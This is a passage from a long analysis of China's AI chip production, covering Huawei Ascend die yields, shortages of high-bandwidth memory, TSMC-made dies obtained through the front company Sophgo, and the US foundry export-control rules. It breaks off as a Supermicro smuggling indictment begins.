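It is also wasteful. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, against about 90% at TSMC. This share is called the yield, and it depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects land on the wafer at random, then

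yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

An Ascend 910B die covers about 6.7 square centimetres. With 0.113 defects per square centimetre of wafer, 47% of dies that size would work, compared with 89% of phone processors measuring one square centimetre. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that phone processors were the better commercial use of SMIC's scarce capacity.

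A working processor die still needs HBM, which is also hard to make. The manufacturer makes thousands of tiny vertical connections through each memory die, then stacks and bonds the dies, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

Packaging causes further losses. A 910C has two main dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten pieces were attached correctly 96.5% of the time, only about 70% of the finished packages would work, and the good chips in the rest would usually be wasted.

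### Counting the dies, then the memory

The researcher Erich Grunewald put numbers on these steps in a 2026 estimate. He began with the dies:

- SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or 720,000 a year.
- Huawei gets 75% of them, which is 540,000.
- Huawei uses half of its share for AI chips, which is 270,000.
- Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 666 square millimetres, which makes 21.6 million candidates.
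- About 47% of them work.

That comes to some 9 to 10 million good dies. (A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but about a quarter of it is wasted at the edge because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular.) Each 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for nearly 5 million chips before packaging losses, or well over 3 million after them.

For memory, Grunewald assumed that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, could produce 7 million HBM stacks:

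7,000,000 ÷ 8 stacks per chip × 0.70 packaging yield ≈ 612,000 Ascend 910Cs

These chips would use about 1.75 million dies, less than a fifth of the supply. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 470,000 H100s, roughly what China had bought legally before the H200. If Huawei had enough memory for every die, the total would be more than five times larger.

Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about CXMT. In September 2025 they expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they estimated would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The lower figure assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses. With Grunewald's 70% packaging yield, it falls to 175,000.

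Grunewald's die count rests on several guesses, but memory would still be scarcer than dies even if some of them were very wrong. If the figures for SMIC's wafer capacity and Huawei's share of it are right, the yield would have to be about 8%, not the estimated 47%, for dies to be as scarce as memory.

Grunewald's wafer count could also be too high. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that SMIC wanted to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, a third of his figure. With 20,000 wafers a month and his other assumptions unchanged, Huawei would get 3.4 million dies, enough for about 1.2 million 910Cs after packaging losses. This is still twice as many as 7 million stacks would allow.

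*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives a similar range for 2027. With a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity and the report's lowest assumed yields, SMIC and Huawei could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascends. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, they could make enough for more than 6 million. The report concludes that HBM will keep the number of finished chips below what the dies would allow.

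Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks support this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

### The foreign stockpile

Until recently Huawei did not need Chinese HBM, because Samsung had sold China so much. BIS announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, after months of press reports about the plan, and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million it sold directly to China. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

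Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. Two Taiwanese companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied Chinese buyers with chips that did not work but had HBM attached, presumably so the buyers could remove the HBM. Patel and colleagues think this trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025.

They expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, and the shipment figures make that plausible. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C uses eight memory stacks, and if a 910B uses four, the chips shipped over the two years contain about 8 million. At a 70% packaging yield, making them would have used about 11 million stacks, and other Chinese chipmakers needed some of the remaining 2 million.

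(Huawei did not have to wait for SMIC in those years either, since it also had a stock of TSMC-made dies.)

The shipment figures are disputed. ChinaTalk gives a similar total, 1.25 million. Blablová and Rahman, relying on press reports, gave only 200,000 910Bs for 2024 and a target of 400,000 chips of both kinds for 2025. Huawei's revenue fits the higher counts better. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip sales at $7.5 billion, enough to buy about 560,000 910Cs at early 2026 prices. But Huawei also sells complete systems, so part of that money may have paid for other equipment.

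### CXMT's slow start

By late 2026 CXMT was still far from filling the gap. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce any type of HBM in volume.

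According to that survey, only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's stacks performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026, with an expansion in 2027.

A $2.5 billion plant for packaging HBM in Shanghai should be ready at about the same time. Its reported capacity is 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is one finished stack, the plant could supply only enough HBM for 45,000 910Cs a year, before packaging losses. That seems very little for the money, so "units" may mean wafers.

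All this makes Grunewald's figure of 7 million stacks look too high for 2026. Even Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2 million may have been too high.

CXMT has enough wafers to make HBM in volume. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 a month, and Patel and colleagues think that less than half of its capacity could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But it lacks experience with stacking and the tools to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. It may also have little reason to hurry, because the worldwide memory shortage has given it a gross margin of about 85% on its main business, and moving wafers to HBM means giving up some of those sales. But Chinese AI chipmakers are paying several times the world price for HBM on the grey market, which should make producing it attractive even at a poor yield.

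Huawei may have another source of HBM. It says it has designed its own for the 950 series, though it has no memory factory and has not named the manufacturer. In May, Tom's Hardware described this memory as jointly developed with CXMT, but the site's November survey treats the maker as unknown.

The other candidates to make HBM look weak. Since early 2024, XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a line to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but it has no confirmed production. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company that Huawei reportedly backs, is still building its factory, and the analyst Jim Handy doubts that its 28-nanometre line could make HBM at all.

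### Plans and results in 2026

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. But if Patel and colleagues are right that Huawei shipped 653,000 910Cs in 2025, making 600,000 in 2026 would be a small decline.

The die target is the more useful number. It is about a sixth of what Grunewald thinks SMIC could supply, and close to the 1.75 million dies he estimates Huawei has enough memory to use. Huawei could have set the target this low because its memory supply is limited or because chip production is going much worse than Grunewald assumed, and the target alone doesn't show which.

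By May 2026 Huawei had shifted its plan to the newer generation. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year and, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue, at least 60% more than in 2025. The two figures are roughly consistent. At prices between 60,000 and 80,000 yuan a card, 750,000 cards would bring in about $7 billion to $9 billion, and a few hundred thousand 910Cs could account for the rest of the revenue.

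The source of the memory is harder to explain. Huawei's first card with a 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, so 750,000 cards would need 84 million gigabytes. That equals more than 5 million of the 16-gigabyte stacks used in the 910C, before packaging losses. CXMT almost certainly did not make that much in 2026.

Huawei probably missed the target. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reported in October that, according to Xu, there were still few 950PRs on the market. Systems built on the 950DT, which is intended mainly for training, were still being tested, and he expected supply in volume at the end of the year or early in 2027. Xu urged suppliers to go "a little faster" and make "a little more". He also said Ascend's share of the Chinese market was probably larger than NVIDIA's, but gave no figures.

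Prices give the best evidence about what was scarce. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report from September, lists these:

| Huawei card | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 (January) | more than 110,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 (January) | more than 80,000 |
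| Ascend 950DT | 20% to 50% increase since July | more than 250,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same die and differ mainly in their memory, yet the DT costs about three times as much. The PR uses cheaper, slower HBM that transfers up to 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model, the PR could produce about 23 tokens a second for one user, compared with 46 for a 910C.

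Huawei intends the PR for reading users' prompts, which depends more on arithmetic, and the DT for writing answers. This is a sensible way to use a limited supply of good memory. It also makes the PR less exposed to the HBM shortage than the 910C was, so for this chip the supply of dies may matter more than Grunewald's calculation suggests.

Some evidence suggests that it does. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer device business, said on 29 September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand and that phones and Ascend chips were competing for the same capacity. Yu's job gives him reason to put phones first, and he said Huawei could still meet its current phone shipments. But his remark is hard to reconcile with a surplus of 8 million Ascend dies. SMIC makes the 950PR on a newer process, N+3, which may yield less than the one Grunewald had in mind, and Huawei's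 rivals also want wafers.

Dies and memory are therefore both in short supply in late 2026. Memory still looks like the harder limit, especially for the chips Chinese developers most want. With more wafers, Huawei could make more 950PRs, but it cannot mass-produce the 950DT without fast HBM. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At the September price they would cost about $6 billion, equal to half of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026.

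### The machines behind the chips

How long these limits last depends partly on whether SMIC and CXMT can buy and maintain foreign equipment. Foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools, according to Goujon and colleagues.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, but they don't always restrict the same tools or act at the same time. The US government has usually exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from its own rules, expecting their governments to adopt matching ones. Patel and colleagues report that the matching rules often came six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of tools. CXMT did this in 2024, when it expected the US to blacklist it, but the US did not. In September 2025, CXMT could still buy advanced Japanese equipment for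 making the vertical connections in HBM.

The rules also allow ASML to sell its NXT:1980 series of DUV machines to China, even to some SMIC sites, although these machines can print 7-nanometre chips.

Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, and is adding two factories for its own chips. Tom's Hardware reports that these could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines do now. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, is trying to copy the foreign machines.

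Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese toolmakers were gaining on foreign competitors. Sales by the five largest grew at an annual rate of 36% over seven quarters to early 2026, while those of the five leading foreign firms in China fell by 3% a year. These figures exclude lithography, which is the main exception to the trend. Huxiu notes that China's EUV machine is still in development.

The chipmaking tools China already has need spare parts and regular service from their manufacturers. In August 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop providing both for export-controlled tools in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues expect that, if the restrictions were enforced, the tools would degrade and eventually fail. Losing parts and service could hurt SMIC's output more than another ban on new sales, since SMIC has had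 years to stockpile tools but much less chance to secure engineers who can repair them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of tungsten, magnets and other materials that the toolmakers need.

Patel and colleagues think the controls worked. They estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, compared with the roughly 300,000 they expected if smuggling stopped. This comparison somewhat overstates the controls' effect, since it assumes that SMIC would have used all its spare capacity to make Ascends and that suppliers would have sold Huawei 40 million HBM stacks during a worldwide shortage. Even so, Huawei's difficulties since the foreign stockpile ran down suggest that the HBM rule has had a large effect, though about a year later than it might have without the four-week gap.

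### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei's individual chips can't match NVIDIA's, so it links more of them together. In a 2025 speech, Huawei said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" and that it had to build computing power with the processes it could get.

Huawei's answer is the SuperPoD, a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work almost like one machine. If the 70-gigabyte model is spread evenly over eight 910Cs, each chip reads less than 9 gigabytes for every token. All eight read at once, so the upper limit rises from 46 tokens a second to about 370. In practice the gain is smaller, because the chips must exchange results after every layer of the network.

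Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips and can perform about 289,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips of the B200's generation, can perform roughly 160,000 to 180,000 trillion. Huawei's system therefore uses more than five times as many chips to deliver less than twice the computing power. Its links are also slower, with less than half the bandwidth per chip of NVIDIA's NVLink, according to Blablová and Rahman.

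Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) cites the company's own simulation of a cluster of 100,000 chips. Building the cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips, instead of ordinary eight-chip servers, raised the share of the chips' peak computing power that went into useful training by a factor of 2.75. Huawei also says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in the ordinary cluster. Removing 40% would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so either communication's share in the simulation was nearer 64% or the SuperPoDs helped in some other way. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the 910C generation, which at full size would contain 384,000 chips.

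The CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as NVIDIA's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. But it also does more computing, and Goujon and colleagues put its power use at 2.5 times NVIDIA's for the same amount of computing.

The extra power that Huawei's systems use matters less in China, which has electricity to spare. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could supply enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice as much as the United States, partly because its coal plants run less than half the time. Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, so that supply would still support the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. Data centres in countries with less spare power would have more trouble running Huawei's systems, which is one reason they may sell poorly abroad even if Huawei eventually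 has enough of them.

The bigger drawback is that making up for weak chips with numbers takes more dies and more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the same work, and Huawei is short of HBM. Better links between chips can get more out of those Huawei has already made, but they don't increase its chip supply.

### The roadmap to 2029

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of its next generation of Ascend chips. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with about twice the computing power of its predecessor.

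According to Huawei, the Atlas 960E, a SuperPoD built on the Ascend 960, has up to 4,096 chips and performs 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 1,950 trillion per chip. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, performs nearly 2,000 trillion, so the best Ascend chip of 2027 should roughly match it in 8-bit arithmetic.

It follows that a 950, with half the 960's performance, equals about half an H100. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 but also at 2.8 times the H20, and these can't both be right in 8-bit arithmetic, where 2.8 H20s are only about 0.42 of an H100. The lower figure fits Huawei's numbers much better. At half an H100 each, the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei hoped to make in 2026 would add up to about 370,000 H100e, less than the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues count for 2025, which equal about 500,000. (The 910C's rating rests on an assumed 8-bit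 speed, so the true difference may be smaller.)

The 960 will also need more memory than the 910C. The Atlas 960E has up to a petabyte of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip, which is roughly twice as much as a 910C has. CXMT would have to double its HBM output just for Huawei to make the same number of chips.

The new SuperPoD replaces 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 optical units built close to the chips, which Huawei says saves 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. But the system is smaller than Huawei first planned. The company's earlier roadmap had an Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips.

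Epoch AI (2026) expects that China will not close the gap this decade even if Huawei keeps to its roadmap and the memory makers reach their targets. NVIDIA can use the same techniques as Huawei and also buy chips from factories with EUV. Huawei's main long-term hope is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of arithmetic circuits to fit more into the same area. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, while NVIDIA plans to ship its own stacked design, Feynman, in 2028 on a far more advanced process.

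### The other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's Chinese rivals have sold nearly as many AI chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates, which cover Enflame, Iluvatar and Moore Threads only up to about mid-2025.

| Maker | Estimated chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 201,800 | 0.34 |
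| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

The nine smaller makers account for about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to about 204,000 H100s, and Huawei accounts for 1.25 million chips, equivalent to 701,000 H100s. The total is about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. ChinaTalk left out at least two companies, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, that have shipped 10,000 chips or more but have not published specifications.

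Most of these chips are about as fast at arithmetic as an H20, but they may not match its memory bandwidth. They are useful mainly for inference and smaller training jobs, and for companies that want a second supplier. T-Head and Kunlunxin can also count on their parent companies as customers.

The table already understates the smaller firms. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips for the year and had given ByteDance chips meant for Iluvatar's own use. The 100,000 chips are almost twice as many as Iluvatar had sold to all customers by mid-2025. Huawei is still ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar.

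More chip designers will not by themselves produce many more good chips, because designers that want HBM compete with Huawei for it. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases. Some inference chips instead use the kind of memory found in phones, which CXMT makes in volume. This memory has much lower bandwidth than HBM, and Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for running leading models at large scale.

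## The TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei through front companies

Many of the Ascends that Huawei has sold contain dies from TSMC in Taiwan rather than SMIC. US rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made Ascend dies that other companies had ordered. Most accounts name Sophgo, a chip designer in the Chinese city of Xiamen. The usual estimate is about 2.9 million dies, enough for more computing power than China had bought legally before the H200.

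### The match in the 910B

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the ban, but earlier reports had said that SMIC made the 910B. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a 910B and found that TSMC had made the die, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* On 11 November the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips from its 7-nanometre and newer production lines.

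Sophgo was a believable customer for a large AI die. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, it designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and Chinese universities and police stations have bought them. It is also an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines and needs TSMC for its own chips. Because Bitmain had so much to lose, heise online considered Sophgo an unlikely partner for Huawei.

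The origin of the dies is well established. TSMC acted on the finding, and TechInsights later identified TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

It is less clear how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei* reports that Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that Huawei said TSMC had built no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei without qualification. Neither account comes from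 a court ruling or a published settlement.

Even so, Sophgo's denial is hard to believe. A die has to follow the design of the chip it goes into, so a company could hardly order Huawei's die by accident. Sophgo might have sold the dies to a middleman, but somebody must still have given Sophgo the design.

Sophgo may not have been the only buyer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote of "shell companies" in the plural, and the House committee's letter says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

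### A Chinese chip from a foreign factory

Huawei designed these dies, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, so they don't fit well under either domestic production or smuggling. The US government could end the supply by writing to TSMC, but it can't cut off SMIC's finished dies that way. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) also treats foreign production of Chinese designs as a separate route to computing power, alongside rental and diversion through third countries.

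Smugglers of NVIDIA chips usually lie about where a finished product is going. In this case, TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, but the orders concealed that Huawei would get the dies, and probably also concealed how fast the dies were.

The dies were too fast for Sophgo to have lawfully received them even for its own use, at least once the October 2023 rule took effect. The 910B's TPP of 6,016 is well above the threshold of 4,800. The slowest published variant would have a TPP of 4,480, but on a die of about 665 square millimetres that gives a performance density of 6.7, and the rule covered chips with that TPP if their performance density was 5.92 or more. So TSMC either received false specifications or received accurate ones and failed to apply the rule.

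The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes how a factory can miss this. A customer's contract may forbid the factory to analyse the design file, and the chip's speed is hard to determine from that file anyway. The factory may never see the finished product. BIS had told factories to look out for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but a bare die has no HBM attached. BIS also later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its limits.

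### Penalties so far

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis, which published the Ascend production estimates by Patel and colleagues, values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which would put the maximum fine at about $1 billion.

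TSMC doesn't seem to have intended any of this, but it may still be liable. Tweakers reports that an analyst told Reuters the risk of the technology ending up with a company like Huawei had been too high.

The House committee's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025) records that its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the Commerce Department in December 2025 for "holding TSMC accountable". But in his August 2026 letter he still called the $1 billion penalty "potential", so TSMC had apparently not settled by then, almost two years after the teardown.

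The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip* reports that the Biden administration planned to put Sophgo on the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies that exporters may supply only with a licence. Tweakers reports that the administration did so. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to the list in what it calls the Foundry Entity List rule, 14 of them under China and two under Singapore. Huawei was already on the list.

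### What the dies were worth

SemiAnalysis's count of 2.9 million dies has been widely repeated, including by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. The House committee's figure of "nearly three million" probably also comes from SemiAnalysis, because the committee's letter cites the firm for the value of the wafers. CSIS's figure comes from US officials, who told it that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

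Each 910C needs two dies, and about 70% of finished packages work on Grunewald's estimate:

2,900,000 ÷ 2 = 1,450,000 Ascend 910Cs at most

1,450,000 × 0.70 ≈ 1,015,000 working chips

1,015,000 × 0.77 ≈ 782,000 H100e

The officials' minimum of 2 million dies gives 700,000 working chips, or about 539,000 H100e. Both results exceed the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally before the H200.

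Huawei had just enough memory to use the TSMC dies. At four HBM stacks per die, 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks, and China had stockpiled an estimated 13 million foreign-made stacks. This left little memory for dies from SMIC, so the TSMC dies may have added less to Huawei's total output than their number suggests, although they spared Huawei from waiting for SMIC to produce dies.

The 2.9 million dies cost $500 million, or about $170 each, which was very little for what Huawei got. A million 910Cs would sell for about $13 billion at the January 2026 price, though Huawei also had to pay for memory and packaging. Any fine would fall on TSMC, and even the maximum would be less than a tenth of that $13 billion.

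### When the stock ran out

Huawei denies having had the dies, so it has not said when it used the last of them. The shipment figures allow a rough estimate.

Patel and colleagues count about 650,000 910Cs and 660,000 910Bs shipped by Huawei in 2024 and 2025, containing nearly 2 million dies. Allowing for packaging losses of 30% for the 910C and about 16% for the simpler 910B, Huawei would have needed about 2.65 million dies. The TSMC stock could therefore have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years, with about 250,000 dies left over.

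If Huawei used only TSMC dies, the stock would have run out in early 2026, or around September 2025 if it had 2 million dies. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so the true date is probably later in both cases, unless packaging losses were worse than Grunewald assumed.

The physical evidence is consistent with these dates but doesn't narrow them much. TechInsights published its 910C findings in October 2025, but Huawei could have packaged the samples months earlier. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so Huawei can use any leftover 910B dies only in its older chips.

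Most of the 701,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Huawei could thus have come from TSMC-made dies. Huawei's foreign dies and foreign memory probably ran low within months of each other, so the HBM controls alone can't explain its shortage in 2026.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded to the case with what the industry calls the foundry due-diligence rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. Under that presumption, exporting the chip anywhere in the world requires a licence.

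Many phone and car processors also come from these processes, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets them out:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
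- An approved packaging company does the packaging and verifies the number.

The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. BIS chose transistor count because a foundry can check it with the packaging company, whereas the foundry often has to rely on the customer's word for a chip's speed.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Authorized designers get less scrutiny in advance. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country that BIS trusts on export controls, and must not have a Chinese parent. They also fill in a vetting form for the foundry, and the foundry reports their products and quantities to BIS every quarter.

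The rule would have stopped Sophgo's orders if TSMC had followed it. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized, and the House committee's letter describes the dies as unpackaged, so no trusted company would have counted the transistors in the finished chip. Under the rule, Chinese designers could still order smaller chips if TSMC or an approved company packaged them.

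### A licence requirement in the wrong rule

The foundry rule set out the presumption, but the worldwide licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce that rule. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July 2026 letter to Kessler that this had left the foundry rule with no force and returned the United States to its position before the Huawei case.

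That is slightly overstated, because the older licence requirement for China still applied, so TSMC could not lawfully have sent such dies to Sophgo in Xiamen. The gap was for designers outside China, such as a front company in Singapore or Malaysia. Moolenaar, a Republican, more cautiously called the problem an ambiguity and wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion, which suggests he knew of no case.

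### The changes of November 2026

BIS fixed this in the same rule that restricted remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and gives the foundry controls their own licence requirement. A foundry now needs a licence to export a controlled chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Moolenaar had proposed much the same fix in August.

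BIS also removed both transistor-count options for designers located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and for designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. According to ETNews, the worry is that a Chinese company could set up a front in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips that each stay under the limit, and order them from a Taiwanese or Korean foundry.

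TSMC reacted within days. It is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Some Chinese designers had been using its 7-nanometre process until then, and most will now have to use less advanced 28- or 40-nanometre processes.

According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held back some shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied, and a source complained of delays for phone and car chips and for start-ups across Asia. It is hard to judge how serious this is because, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) points out, the reports don't give the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

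### Could it happen again?

An openly Chinese company, or its subsidiary in Singapore, would now find it very hard to repeat what Sophgo apparently did. The remaining risk is that a designer in a trusted country hides who is behind it. An authorized designer can still overcome the presumption with its own statement about the chip's performance, and being in Taiwan doesn't guarantee good conduct. CoAsia and Faraday, both Taiwanese, supplied Chinese buyers with HBM after the controls.

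This risk should shrink in 2027. Authorized designers had until April 2026 to apply for approved status, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. Applicants keep their authorized status for 180 days, so a company that applies on the last day could use it until the end of June. After that, a front company would have to pass a review by several US agencies.

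The size of the orders is another obstacle for a new front company. At TSMC's yields, 2.9 million dies would take about 40,000 wafers, and a little-known designer that ordered so many should stand out in the quarterly reports. But TSMC could see the size of Sophgo's orders in 2023 and 2024, and it kept filling them until TechInsights took apart a 910B. The reports will help only if someone at BIS checks them for suspicious orders. A new front company would also have to find HBM for its dies, which is much harder than it was in 2024.

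Israeli designers have the best grounds for complaint. Israel is not among the countries whose designers can be authorized, so those who design advanced chips there face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Approval may also be slow. BIS extended the deadline in April partly because it needed more time to process applications.

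BIS says it chose the trusted countries because they belong to export control regimes and have an interest in preventing diversion. Those criteria are reasonable for sorting countries but a poor test of an individual company, and the Sophgo case did not involve Israel. BIS could approve established Israeli designers quickly, or let them use the authorized route with the same ownership checks as Taiwanese companies, without reopening the way for Chinese front companies. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

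## The Supermicro server case and the market for smuggled chips

Chinese buyers have also used front companies to get finished NVIDIA chips, usually inside complete servers. The largest indictment so far involves AI servers built by Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), a Californian company. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its founders and two other men with conspiring to send its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. One of the three men has pleaded guilty.

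Smuggled chips come without NVIDIA's support and cost far more than the same chips elsewhere. Demand for them is strong all the same.

### The charges

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, calling Supermicro "the U.S. Manufacturer" and its customer "Company-1". The defendants are:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development;
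- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office;
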